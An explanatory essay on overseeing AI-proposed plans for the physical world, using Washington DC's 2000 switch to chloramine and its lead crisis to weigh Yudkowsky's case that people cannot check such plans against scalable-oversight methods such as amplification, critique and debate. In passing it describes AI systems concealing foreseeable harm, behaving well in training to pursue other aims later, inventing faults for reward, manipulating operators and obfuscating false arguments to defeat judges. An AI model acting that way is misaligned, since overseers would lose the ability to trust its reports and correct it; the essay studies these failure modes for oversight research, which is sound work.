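# Overseeing AI-proposed plans for the physical world when people cannot evaluate the consequences

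## Plans whose effects come late or cannot be seen

When an AI system proposes a plan for the physical world, such as a new way to treat a city's drinking water or distribute its medicines, someone has to approve or reject the plan before anyone knows what it will do. A plan here means a sequence of actions submitted for approval before anyone carries it out. The overseer is the person or institution, with or without AI help, that approves or rejects the plan. Regulators, engineers and hospital boards have long done this work with plans that people wrote. It gets harder when the proposer knows more than the overseer and produces plans faster than anyone can study them.

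Code and mathematics are easier to check than physical plans. A reviewer who doubts a program can run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where a failure does no harm, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof almost at once. The difference is one of degree, since a security hole can go unnoticed in well-tested code for years. Physical plans mostly can't be tested this way before they are carried out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents that operate software, robots and laboratory equipment, points out that physical systems bring sensing errors, wear and consequences that an operator cannot always undo. It also finds that methods for verifying what such agents have done lag behind the agents' growing ability to act, and that researchers often test those methods only in settings they can reset.

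### Four properties that defeat evaluation

A delayed effect arrives after the overseer has to decide, and often after the proposer has received credit for the plan. An effect can also go unmeasured because no instrument detects it or because nobody looks where it occurs. Where many causes interact, a plan does harm only in combination with conditions that other people set at other times. Its success elsewhere is then weak evidence that it is safe, and any harm is hard to trace back to it. If the effect is irreversible, learning that the plan was bad does not help the overseer much, because the plan cannot be undone.

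*Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) describes a housing development in Maine where a new system removed arsenic from the water but also changed the water's chemistry, so that lead at the tap rose above 1,000 parts per billion. Six of the 36 residents who gave blood had lead levels at or above the threshold at which US health authorities intervened at the time.

A health service might close its regional medicine stores and supply every hospital from one warehouse, and its accounts would show the saving within months. The harm would appear only if a flood or a strike shut the warehouse during an epidemic. That may not happen for fifteen years, and nobody can stage it as a test.

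Suppose a farm ministry releases an imported wasp to control a crop pest and counts fewer pests by the end of the season. The wasp might also attack native insects, but this could take decades to show, and hardly anyone surveys native insects. Nobody can recapture the wasps once they are released.

### Washington's water

The change of disinfectant in Washington, D.C., in 2000 had all four properties, and investigators later documented it in unusual detail. Three bodies shared responsibility for the city's drinking water, according to *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Washington Aqueduct, run by the Army Corps of Engineers, treated the water. The District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority (WASA) bought it, delivered it to homes and tested it at the tap. The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection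 Agency (EPA) oversaw both.

Chlorine reacts with natural material in river water to form by-products that may cause cancer and harm pregnancies. To meet a new federal limit on these by-products, the Aqueduct switched on 1 November 2000 to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that forms fewer of them. The by-products fell dramatically, according to DC Water's 2004 press release, *WASA ANALYSIS INDICATES CHLORINE ADDITION MAY REDUCE LEAD CONCENTRATIONS*.

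The problem arose inside the old lead service pipes that joined about 23,000 of the city's 130,000 residences to the water main. A mineral crust, or scale, coated the inside of these pipes. EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007) reconstructs the likely sequence. In the mid-1990s the Aqueduct had raised the dose of chlorine, a strong oxidant, to control bacteria. The higher dose probably turned the scale into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves even when the water's pH is low. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, and under it the scale reverted to other lead minerals, which dissolve far more readily when pH is low or unsteady. Washington's pH was both, having swung between about 7.0 and 8.9 for years. From July 2000, EPA had also let the Aqueduct and WASA work to a lower minimum pH, at their request.

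So the high chlorine dose had been compensating for a weakness in the pH, though nobody had designed it to do that. The federal Lead and Copper Rule was based on the chemistry of the ordinary minerals and did not account for lead dioxide. EPA blamed the combination of conditions rather than any single event, and added that other cities with lead plumbing could make the same switch without exceeding the limit. The switch may also have done harm elsewhere. *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines* (Miranda, Kim and colleagues, 2006) linked 7,270 records from a North Carolina county and found signs that chloramine raised children's blood lead, though less so in newer housing.

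WASA did measure lead, but it took few samples. In February 2000, nine months before the switch, EPA had cut the requirement to 50 homes once a year because WASA's results had been good for years. Under the rule, a utility exceeds the action level if more than a tenth of its samples contain over 15 parts per billion of lead (15 micrograms per litre). The table gives WASA's figures, with EPA's later correction, for the 90th percentile, which is the level that nine samples in ten do not exceed.

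| Monitoring period | Samples | Lead at the 90th percentile (µg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 1999 | 55 | 12 |
| July 2000–June 2001, as WASA first reported it | 50 | 8 |
| July 2000–June 2001, as EPA recalculated it in 2004 | 52 | 36 |
| July 2001–June 2002 | 53 | 75 |
| January–June 2003 | 104 | 40 |
| July–December 2003 | 108 | 63 |
| January–June 2004 | 108 | 59 |
| July–December 2004 | 130 | 59 |

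The gap between 8 and 36 came from very few homes. WASA had left out some samples, and an independent inquiry that Renner describes found that five of them were high in lead. EPA's percentages imply that about four of the original 50 samples were over the limit, compared with about nine of the 52 in the corrected set. With the lower figure on file, the reduced sampling continued for another year.

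People discovered the problem slowly, in stages. GAO's *Lead in Tap Water* (2011) recounts that WASA knew by late 2001 that lead exceeded the limit and notified EPA in August 2002. WASA also began to inform customers in 2002, but the independent inquiry faulted its brochure for not making clear that lead had recently jumped. Most residents seem to have learned of the problem in January 2004, more than three years after the switch, when the press reported high lead in over 4,000 homes. That April the Aqueduct went back to chlorine for a few weeks of routine maintenance, and lead readings from those weeks suggested that chloramine was the cause. EPA published its full study of the causes in August 2007.

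The Aqueduct could not go back to chlorine permanently. Its general manager told The Washington Times (2004) that a return to chlorine would break EPA's rules, and said of the link between chloramine and lead that "we didn't know it at the time". In August 2004 the Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor, which experts expected to take a year or more to bring lead below the limit.

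The health studies took longer still, and the first was flawed. *Blood Lead Levels in Residents of Homes with Elevated Lead* (2004), from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was published six weeks after the city asked for help. It covered 201 residents of homes with more than 300 parts per billion of lead in the water, and none had blood lead above the official level of concern, which for children was 10 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). But the residents gave blood in early 2004, long after the switch, and about half of the households reported using a water filter. A second analysis, of the city's routine blood tests, was more informative. Between 2000 and 2003, the share of results at 5 µg/dL or more fell from 22.7% to 15.6% in homes without lead pipes, but only from 32.4% to 31.2% in homes with them.

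An editorial note in the same article conflated the two analyses and stated that no children had reached 10 µg/dL. This was false, because some children in the routine tests had. GAO traced how others then used the statement. A newspaper in another city with lead in its school taps cited the article to play down the danger, and WASA's 2008 fact sheet gave the impression that the water had not affected children's health. CDC published its corrections in 2010. That May, it told local health officials that it had obtained nearly 14,000 blood results missing from the original set of 9,765. The fuller data confirmed an association between lead in the water and lead in blood.

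Marc Edwards, an environmental engineer at Virginia Tech, and colleagues at the city's children's hospital studied the children most likely to be harmed, those aged 16 months or younger when the crisis began. The share of these children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL rose from 0.5% to almost 5% in the second half of 2001 and did not return to its old level until about 2005, according to Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning*. Edwards later reported that fetal deaths in the city rose in the same years, a finding announced in Virginia Tech's *Consumption of lead contaminated water may increase risk of miscarriages* (2013). According to PHLR's summary, the increase reached 63% by 2001 and lead was a possible cause. Citywide rates cannot show more than a possible cause, because they do not include what each mother drank.

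Ending a child's exposure to lead does not undo the harm. *Lead in Drinking Water and Human Blood Lead Levels*, by Brown and Margolis, cites evidence that the effects of early exposure on children's development persist into their second decade, and notes that lead stays in bone for decades. It also gives a reason why such harm goes unseen. Inspectors looked for paint, and only 15 of 35 federally funded lead-poisoning programmes routinely tested the water in the homes of children with raised blood lead.

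### Unknown harm and concealed harm

The Washington case contains two different failures. In November 2000, as far as anyone has shown, nobody foresaw the harm. Science News reports Edwards's view that no one had realised chlorine was helping to hold lead inside the pipes. By late 2001, WASA had results that its overseer did not. The independent inquiry concluded that WASA's managers had chosen to downplay some of the lead findings in public, and the chair of WASA's board acknowledged mistakes while also blaming the design of the federal rule. Whether anyone meant to deceive EPA is a separate question. For an overseer of AI systems, the nearest equivalent to this second failure is concealed harm, which the proposing system can foresee but does not report.

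Unknown harm and concealed harm need different remedies. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and in critique, one system lists the faults in another's work. Both methods can reveal only what some participant knows or can work out. An auditor with the laboratory slips could have found the missing samples of 2001 quickly. A panel of critics in 2000 who had never thought about lead dioxide would have had no objection to raise. An overseer needs new facts to guard against unknown harm, for example from trials on old pipe or from switching one district first and sampling heavily at the tap. Guarding against concealed harm requires access to the proposer's records and somebody with a motive to search them.

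Some harms fall between these two because known facts already imply them but nobody has noticed. EPA cites work published in 2001, the year after the switch, for the low solubility of lead dioxide, so the missing fact was nearly available when the switch was made. A capable AI system might have inferred the danger from general chemistry in 2000, or it might have missed it, as the human specialists did.

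### Terms and positions

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable AI system. An essay on an AI-safety forum, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that in the central case people could understand almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI system takes too many actions for that. This describes code review well but the water plan only in part. More months of study might have revealed the chemistry, but no amount of study would have brought the children's blood tests forward to 2000.

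Those blood tests are part of the ground truth, meaning the plan's actual effects, which one would need to know to score an overseer's judgement. In Washington, evidence of these effects emerged piecemeal over more than a decade, and some of them, such as the effect on pregnancies, remain uncertain.

Outcome-based supervision rewards or approves a system's work based on its measured results. If an AI system had proposed the switch and been rewarded based on by-product readings in 2001, it would have received the full reward. In process-based supervision, reviewers judge the quality of the steps before the results are in. They would have asked whether the planner had tested old pipe in the new water, or had checked what else the chlorine was doing.

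There are three broad positions on how to oversee such plans. The first is that people cannot check them, so approval is little more than a formality. The second is that people can check them with AI assistance, through debate, critique or decomposition, which splits a question into smaller ones that the overseer can answer. The third is that the overseer should judge how a plan was made rather than what it will achieve.

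These positions differ on four questions that evidence could help answer. The first is whether anyone, human or machine, can foresee what a plan will do. If not, AI assistants can tell the overseer little, and a careful process can only limit the damage. The second is whether debate and critique help a judge who cannot test the answer, or mainly make the judge more confident. The third is whether an overseer would approve a plan whose author knew of the harm and hid it. The fourth is whether late effects can be measured early, using some quantity that changes before the harm occurs, as lead levels in tap water did in Washington while the official figure was still 8.

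## The case that people cannot check such plans

The best-known argument that people cannot check an advanced AI system's plans comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He made this argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Points 28, 29, 30 and 36 concern whether people can check such plans.

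Yudkowsky was writing about an extreme kind of plan. He thinks that whoever first builds an AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a task big enough to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show how big the task must be. Little in his reasoning about checking depends on that scale. If the reasoning is sound, it applies to any plan whose proposer knows things that the approver does not.

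In point 28 he argues that a system smarter than people in some field will search options they don't, so they cannot foresee all its options or trace all the consequences of the one it picks. In point 29 he adds that a plan takes effect through the real world, which is huge and only partly known, so nobody can tell by inspecting the plan whether its consequences will be good. His strongest claim, in point 30, is that if people could not have made the plan themselves, the system must know something they don't, at least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Their own knowledge will then not be enough to work out everything else it leads to. He writes that a system whose plans people can fully understand in advance is "much weaker than humans in that domain".

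In point 36, Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for one still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics that they don't know. He uses the example to warn that an AI system could manipulate its operators through quirks of the human mind that nobody understands, but it suits physical plans at least as well. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies it to plans directly. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a proposal to run river water over its surfaces, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

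### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A capable AI system considers options that people would not think of.
2. Its plans take effect in a physical world that people know only in part.
3. A plan that people could not have made themselves relies on at least one fact that they do not know.
4. People therefore cannot work out all the effects of such a plan.
5. To approve a plan safely, an overseer must be able to work out all its effects.
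6. So people can safely approve only plans that they could have made themselves, and a system that produces only such plans is weak.

Yudkowsky does not state premise 5, but without it the conclusion does not follow.

Premise 1 is plausible even for systems of modest ability. Arbital points out that a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching in unfamiliar places. The exceptions are very narrow settings such as noughts and crosses, where anyone who knows the basic strategies can hold a perfect player to a draw. But the premise matters less for approval than it seems to, because the overseer has only one plan to judge and mostly doesn't need to know about the thousands that the system discarded. Unfamiliar options become a threat when the system keeps proposing plans until one passes, because the search then favours plans whose faults the overseer cannot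 see.

Nobody disputes premise 2. Engineers have always worked with partial knowledge, and they cope by trying things out. Yudkowsky accepts this, and does not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible for people who had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt that could kill everyone. Premise 2 therefore means that people cannot check a plan by reading it, but they may still be able to check it by trial if they can carry it out on a small scale, watch it for long enough and stop it. They cannot do this with plans whose effects come late, go unmeasured or cannot be undone.

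A trial can show that a machine works without revealing the harm it may cause. If someone had run an air conditioner for thirteenth-century overseers, they would have felt cold air within minutes and could have approved it as a cooler without any physics, but they would have learned nothing about the refrigerant. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in cooling equipment for some forty years before chemists worked out, in the 1970s, that the escaping gas could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

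### Whether an understandable plan must be a weak one

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is less secure. A plan that people could not have made does rest on something they didn't know, but they may be able to confirm it once somebody tells them. Cook (2024) gives the standard example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but someone who could not find them can check a proposed answer in a split second.

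People can check some physical plans that they could not have found themselves. An AI planner might reduce a country's vaccine spoilage by rerouting deliveries, using only the health ministry's existing records of roads, lorries and opening hours. Officials could check the timetable route by route, even though they would not have found it among the millions of possible timetables. Such a system would be much better than people at scheduling, but people would still understand its plans.

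Factoring is unusually easy to check, however, because a single multiplication confirms the answer. In other areas of computing, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. The difficulty of checking also depends heavily on what the checker receives. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking statements that someone else supplies, and formalize the common belief that finding them is harder. An overseer could use this difference by requiring the proposer of an engineering plan to list the mechanisms the plan relies on and the readings it should produce. That would make the intended effects easier to check, but no list of claims covers everything a plan might do to a river or a city,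 and the proposer chooses what goes on the list.

Yudkowsky argues that if people can guarantee they have understood every effect of a system's plan, the system must be less clever than they are. They could not guarantee this about a plan by a person as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them. The argument is persuasive for a system that is trying to deceive. An honest system would explain its plan, and in Arbital's version of the air conditioner example nobody explains how the machine works. An eleventh-century scholar who had a strong pump and was told that air warms when compressed and cools when it expands could have confirmed both by touch. Whether a system must be weak for people to understand its plans therefore depends a good deal on whether it teaches its overseers or misleads them.

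### All effects, or only the catastrophic ones

Premise 5 requires knowing all of a plan's effects, which no regulator has ever done. Nobody knew all the effects of railways or aspirin before approving them, and nobody knows all of them now. Yudkowsky's standard is far lower. In the preamble to his list, he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, an overseer needs only to rule out catastrophe.

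An overseer can sometimes put an upper limit on the damage without knowing what form it will take, which can be much easier than foreseeing everything. A bad timetable for vaccine deliveries spoils at most the vaccines on the lorries, and the ministry can bring back the old timetable within a week. A chemical added to one reservoir reaches only the people who use that water. These limits depend on how much material there is and how far it can travel, so they hold even if the proposer knows chemistry that the overseer doesn't.

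Limits on a plan can fail when it involves living things, since a wasp or an engineered microbe reproduces. Limits also fail when people repeat a harmless-looking plan many times. One leaking refrigerator could not have damaged the ozone layer, but hundreds of millions of appliances could. And to establish that a plan has no catastrophic effect, people would have to rule out every route by which it might cause one, including routes that nobody has discovered.

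If the weaker requirement replaces premise 5, the conclusion is only that people cannot safely approve, by inspection alone, a plan whose worst effects they cannot limit. This narrower conclusion is still serious. It covers the pivotal acts Yudkowsky had in mind and many plans to release organisms, but leaves out most scheduling and much engineering.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies it to a different kind of AI output, research on how to make more advanced AI safe. Although they call the argument secondary, they say without qualification that people cannot tell which of the proposed solutions are right. They argue that developers who find faults can keep asking the system for more ideas until one is too complicated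 for them to fault, which removes the visible flaws but not the real ones. They add that specialists have failed to separate good plans from bad even when people wrote every plan, nobody was trying to fool them and they had years to think.

That last point is some evidence, but it rests on the two authors' own judgment that their colleagues' plans are poor, which those colleagues would dispute. Still, if capable people disagree for years about whether a plan would work, such plans are hard to judge, whoever is right.

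### Checking is hard among people too

John Wentworth, another researcher on AI alignment, thinks the problem starts well before superhuman machines. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) tries to trace his disagreements with Paul Christiano to a single difference of belief. Christiano argues that people can check AI systems' work with help from AI, and Wentworth reads him as thinking that checking a solution is generally easy. Other researchers who replied, including one who said he shared Christiano's view, called this a misreading.

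Wentworth uses things in his house as evidence, including his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator and water bottle. He claims that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the item because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to do better. For example, a desk chair may hold the neck at a bad angle. The sitter adjusts without thinking, and when the neck hurts hours later, the cause isn't obvious.

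His other examples are closer to engineering. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does, and the company cannot repeatedly test the whole product. If it fails at launch, the worker who made one of the connectors cannot tell whether that part caused the failure. Or suppose a contractor delivers a large piece of software. Writing down exactly what the customer wants, in a form that a computer could check, may take as much work as writing the software.

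Several readers replied that Wentworth had answered the wrong claim. They were defending the claim that checking is *easier* than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. A hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault. One reader observed that he could tell that his pepper grinder grinds pepper but had no idea how to make one. Another accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the stronger claim that most important properties are.

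Wentworth answered that the modest claim is enough. If a system has even one property that people need in order to survive and cannot check, they cannot safely hand the work to someone else. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is deceiving them and whether it is building another AI system. This is a better argument than the one about household goods, but it holds only where a single failure is fatal, so it does not apply to products like chairs.

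An overseer of physical plans has to distinguish plans that would improve on the present from plans that would make it worse. An overseer who rejects a plan rarely has to write a better one, because the usual alternative is to leave things as they are. Whether checking is easier than planning therefore has limited relevance, since a check can be far easier than planning and still fail to distinguish the two kinds of plan.

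The replies also discussed delay. One reader suggested that most harms from household goods take years to appear, but that much useful research, such as programming with automatic tests or checking proofs, gives results at once. A hardware and software engineer with 45 years' experience disagreed, listing zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil as ideas that seemed good until they had been in use, sometimes for decades. He is probably right about physical technology, though the first reader may still be right about mathematics.

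Wentworth admits that testing his claim would take a lot of work, since someone would have to research many different objects in depth, and he doesn't count how many are flawed. A reader who had looked into popular products reported finding mostly clever features. Wentworth also guesses that the engineers who designed the bad products often knew about the flaws, and he blames how their companies work and what sells. If so, the makers know about many flaws that buyers can't see, and an overseer would learn much more by questioning the engineers than by examining the product.

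### The cost of approving only what people understand

If Yudkowsky is right, an overseer can stay safe by rejecting every plan that people do not understand. But the overseer then gives up the most capable plans, and a less careful rival gains by accepting them. Yudkowsky calls this the trade-off between safe and useful.

Whether the restriction is worth its price depends on five quantities. Let *G* be the extra benefit of the best opaque plan over the best plan that people understand, and let *p* be the probability that the opaque plan does some great harm *H*. Let *q* be the amount by which the restriction raises the chance that a rival overtakes the overseer, and *D* the loss if that happens. The restriction costs more than it saves when

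*G* + *qD* > *pH*.

Suppose a health ministry has no rival, so *q* is zero. An opaque plan for distributing medicines would save 1,000 more lives than the plan its staff understand, but has a one in 100 chance of a breakdown that kills 200,000 people. The expected loss from a breakdown is 2,000 lives, so the ministry should refuse the plan. If the plan saved 3,000 more lives instead of 1,000, the ministry should accept it. These numbers are invented, and in practice the ministry would not know the most important one, the chance of a breakdown. If nobody understands the plan, the ministry cannot say with much confidence whether that chance is one in 100 or one in ten.

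Among competitors, even a small handicap adds up. If a firm that uses opaque plans improves its output by 6% a year while a cautious firm manages 4%, the gap is about 4% after two years and 21% after ten. This matters more for armies and drug companies, which have rivals, than for a city's water utility, which usually has none. A regulator can also remove the advantage within its territory by forbidding opaque plans to every competitor. And a rival that uses such plans also bears their harms, unless the harms fall on other people.

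Rivals matter most in Yudkowsky's scenario, because he expects others to match the leader's capability within about six months to two years, and one of them then to destroy the world. A task that would take three months with unrestricted plans could therefore take up to twice as long with plans people can check if the lead is six months, and up to eight times as long if it is two years. Since the leader could accept a modest slowdown, Yudkowsky needs the much stronger claim that no plan people can check would do the job in any amount of time. His main support for it is that nobody in his field has named such a plan. A failed search by a small community is weak evidence, particularly about plans that depend on governments. He does consider an agreement among the powerful to hold back, but thinks it would only delay the disaster unless progress in computing stopped everywhere.

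Those who favour restricting AI systems reply that restriction need not mean giving up so much. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run a company. The child might limit what the adult may do or know and still have a successful company. The child might also have the candidates criticise one another, and then need to check only basic facts. That works if the child can check the decisive facts and the candidates do not collude. In the replies to Wentworth, one reader proposed giving untrusted systems only tasks whose results are easy to check, and building up gradually from there. A plan that overseers cannot understand in January may also be clear to them by June if the system explains it and people test the explanation, in which case the restriction delays the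 plan by five months rather than blocking it.

An overseer who passed only plans that people understood would probably have approved Washington's switch to chloramine. The engineers understood how the switch would reduce by-products, which fell as they expected. They did not know that the high dose of chlorine had been helping to hold the lead in place in the pipes. People's partial knowledge of the world (premise 2) was enough to make the review fail, even though no superior intelligence had proposed the plan. The case supports Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot read off a plan's consequences, and counts against the idea that they are safe with plans they think they understand. Refusing the switch, however, would have left the city with the by-products that the new federal limit was meant to reduce.

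## The case that AI assistance makes checking possible

Paul Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's list in 2022 with his own, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the claim that people could not check an AI system's proposals is probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He writes that it does not match practical experience in research and development, "where verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no examples and says that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, so the remark should be read only as an experienced researcher's impression.

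Other points in the list show that Christiano expects people to have AI help when they judge a plan. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily clever system maximize. He is most optimistic about training in which the reward gets smarter alongside the system, which in practice means that the people judging the system's work would have help from AI systems about as capable as it is. He also expects the first very powerful systems to learn on small tasks with quick feedback, and then to combine those skills in large projects. If he is right, a big engineering plan will consist mostly of pieces that people and machines have practice judging.

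### Whether the checker keeps up with the planner

In December 2022 Christiano discussed this idea with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI-safety company. He described a training process with a Planning AI and a Supervisor AI. Developers pick some of the planner's decisions at random, and people score them with help from the supervisor, whose job is to improve the scoring. If any action the planner knows people would dislike on reflection predictably gets a low score, training favours a planner that tries to produce good actions. Christiano saw two main ways this could fail. The scoring might not be good enough, or the planner might behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later.

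Alfour objected that the planner would eventually have to propose complex and dangerous plans. Developers cannot train on examples of those, so Alfour asked why the supervisor's judgement would extend to them. Christiano asked in return why the planner's ability would extend to such plans if the supervisor's did not. In his design, the two are parts of the same model and get the same data. If the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor gets the result too.

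This is a good answer to the worry that the planner knows more than its checker. Christiano himself pointed out that it may fail when the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences but the supervisor does not use that knowledge when it answers questions. His research concerns such cases. For the overseer, the result is the same as if the planner had deliberately concealed the harm.

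Late effects add a difficulty because training may improve the planning faster than the checking, even if both parts share all their data. A planner can get better at reducing by-products in drinking water because the readings arrive within months, but nobody can score a supervisor's predictions about effects fifteen years away until then.

### Decomposition and critique

An overseer who cannot judge a whole plan may still be able to judge parts of it. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei turned this idea into iterated amplification, a training method that works in rounds.

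1. A person takes a question that is too big to answer alone, such as whether a proposed dam is safe, and splits it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of an AI assistant answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train a new assistant to give, by itself, the answers that the person and the copies gave together.
4. The person starts again with copies of the new assistant, which can handle bigger questions than the old one.

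If every question splits into ten, the assistant after three rounds does the work of a team that answers 1,000 small questions. No member of the team has to understand the whole dam. But adding more copies does not help if nobody asks what happens when the rock under the dam gets wet. Assistants trained on an early assistant's answers can also learn its mistakes.

In critique, an AI critic reviews the whole plan at once and lists its faults, which the overseer then only has to confirm. But if the critic is rewarded whenever the overseer accepts a fault, it may learn to invent plausible ones. Developers can add a second critic to check the first one's objections. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that large-scale training on mathematical proofs has used such a scheme.

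### How debate works

Debate takes this exchange of objections further. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game, which is zero-sum. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them wins. The judge might be instructed to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.

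The proposal depends on the claim that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that, if so, honesty wins under optimal play. Specifically, they hope that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They say that only evidence can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, illustrates the hope with the board game Go. A spectator may be unable to tell from the board who is ahead, but can tell much more easily after watching the game to its end.

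A judge can settle a very large argument by looking at one small piece of it. Suppose the argument for a plan splits into two claims, each of these splits into two more, and so on for twenty levels, which gives about a million small claims at the bottom. Suppose each claim is true exactly when both of its parts are. If the conclusion is false, at least one of its parts is false. An honest opponent picks a false part, then a false part of that, and after twenty choices reaches a small claim that the judge can see is false. If the conclusion is true and the proposer has argued honestly, every part is true and the opponent cannot reach a false claim.

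Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge who can check only short arguments could settle a very large class of problems, called PSPACE, by judging a debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE includes problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but that may take it an extremely long time. The proof assumes that the opponent always knows which part of an argument is false.

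Debaters can also cheat by using one word in different senses in different branches, so that every part of the argument looks right but the whole does not follow. Cross-examination makes this harder by letting the judge or the opponent question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. Inconsistent answers reveal the cheating. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the debaters can also inspect each other's internal workings and show the judge evidence of bad intent. This would help expose concealed harm if such inspection worked reliably.

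### The Washington plan as a debate

Had anyone debated Washington's change of disinfectant in 2000, the argument for it might have looked like this.

- The Aqueduct should switch from chlorine to chloramine.
  - By-products will fall below the new federal limit.
  - Chloramine will keep bacteria under control.
  - The switch will not make tap water more harmful in any other way.
    - Chloramine itself is safe to drink at the planned dose.
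    - The switch will not release lead from the pipes.
      - The water's pH will stay within the range that EPA allows.
      - The scale inside the lead pipes will dissolve no faster than before.
        - Those who know the pipes can say how many there are and where they run.
        - The lead in the scale is in its ordinary mineral forms. (*Human knowledge ran out at this leaf.*)

The last claim was false, since the scale was probably lead dioxide by then. To win, an opponent would have had to choose the lead branch and follow it down to that claim. The debate would have ended in a confident approval, because an opponent who knew only what the specialists knew had little reason to go there, and a judge who got that far would probably have accepted the claim, which the federal rule also relied on.

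An opponent that had worked out the danger from general chemistry could have done better by asking for a laboratory analysis of a piece of old pipe. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) allows search results and sensor readings, as well as human judgement, to settle a leaf. A measurement can therefore count as a leaf if somebody can make it before the decision. This excludes the blood tests of later years, which did not exist yet.

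Whether a judge can decide a leaf also depends on how the debaters word it. A judge in 2000 could not have confidently predicted what the scale would do. But if the claim had been "somebody has tested old Washington pipe in chloraminated water", and nobody had, the judge could have rejected it without knowing any chemistry. This wording puts the burden of proof on the proposer, so ignorance counts against the plan. It also gives every opponent an easy objection, because there is always some test that nobody has run. The overseer then has to decide which missing tests matter.

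### Arguments that people could check in full

Perfect debaters don't exist, so later work studied what debaters with limited computing power can achieve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which the proposer writes out the complete argument, the opponent points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and it can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

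Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. An AI system proposes a plan for the review, justifies it and carries it out, listing the reason for each decision. Suppose it excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the method. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at that study alone. The proposer wins if about three-quarters of them agree that the method has a clear flaw.

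This kind of assistance requires a full argument that people could check step by step if they had enough time. For a large piece of software, this would mean documentation of how and why every part works. An AI planner's timetable for delivering vaccines probably meets the requirement, because each route is simple and can be checked separately. Many structural calculations probably meet it too.

The water plan shows a different limit. The Aqueduct's engineers could have written out their whole case in 2000, and careful human readers might have accepted every step. The theorem guarantees that the honest side can win when "correct" means what people would endorse after patient reflection, together with any available measurements. It doesn't guarantee that the endorsed answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list errors in some of the human judgements as an open problem.

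### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate, in which the proposer reveals the argument one level at a time, doesn't need a complete written case. But a dishonest debater can build a false argument from many plausible steps, so that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the step that fails. Christiano and Beth Barnes, then his colleague at OpenAI, ran into this weakness when they had people debate physics questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of these questions were simple but counterintuitive, and that many came from the textbook *Thinking Physics*. Barnes described the weakness in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

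The clearest example uses the difficulty of factoring. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but does not reveal the factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims separately that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest one has to guess which, and has to guess again when the chosen interval is divided further.

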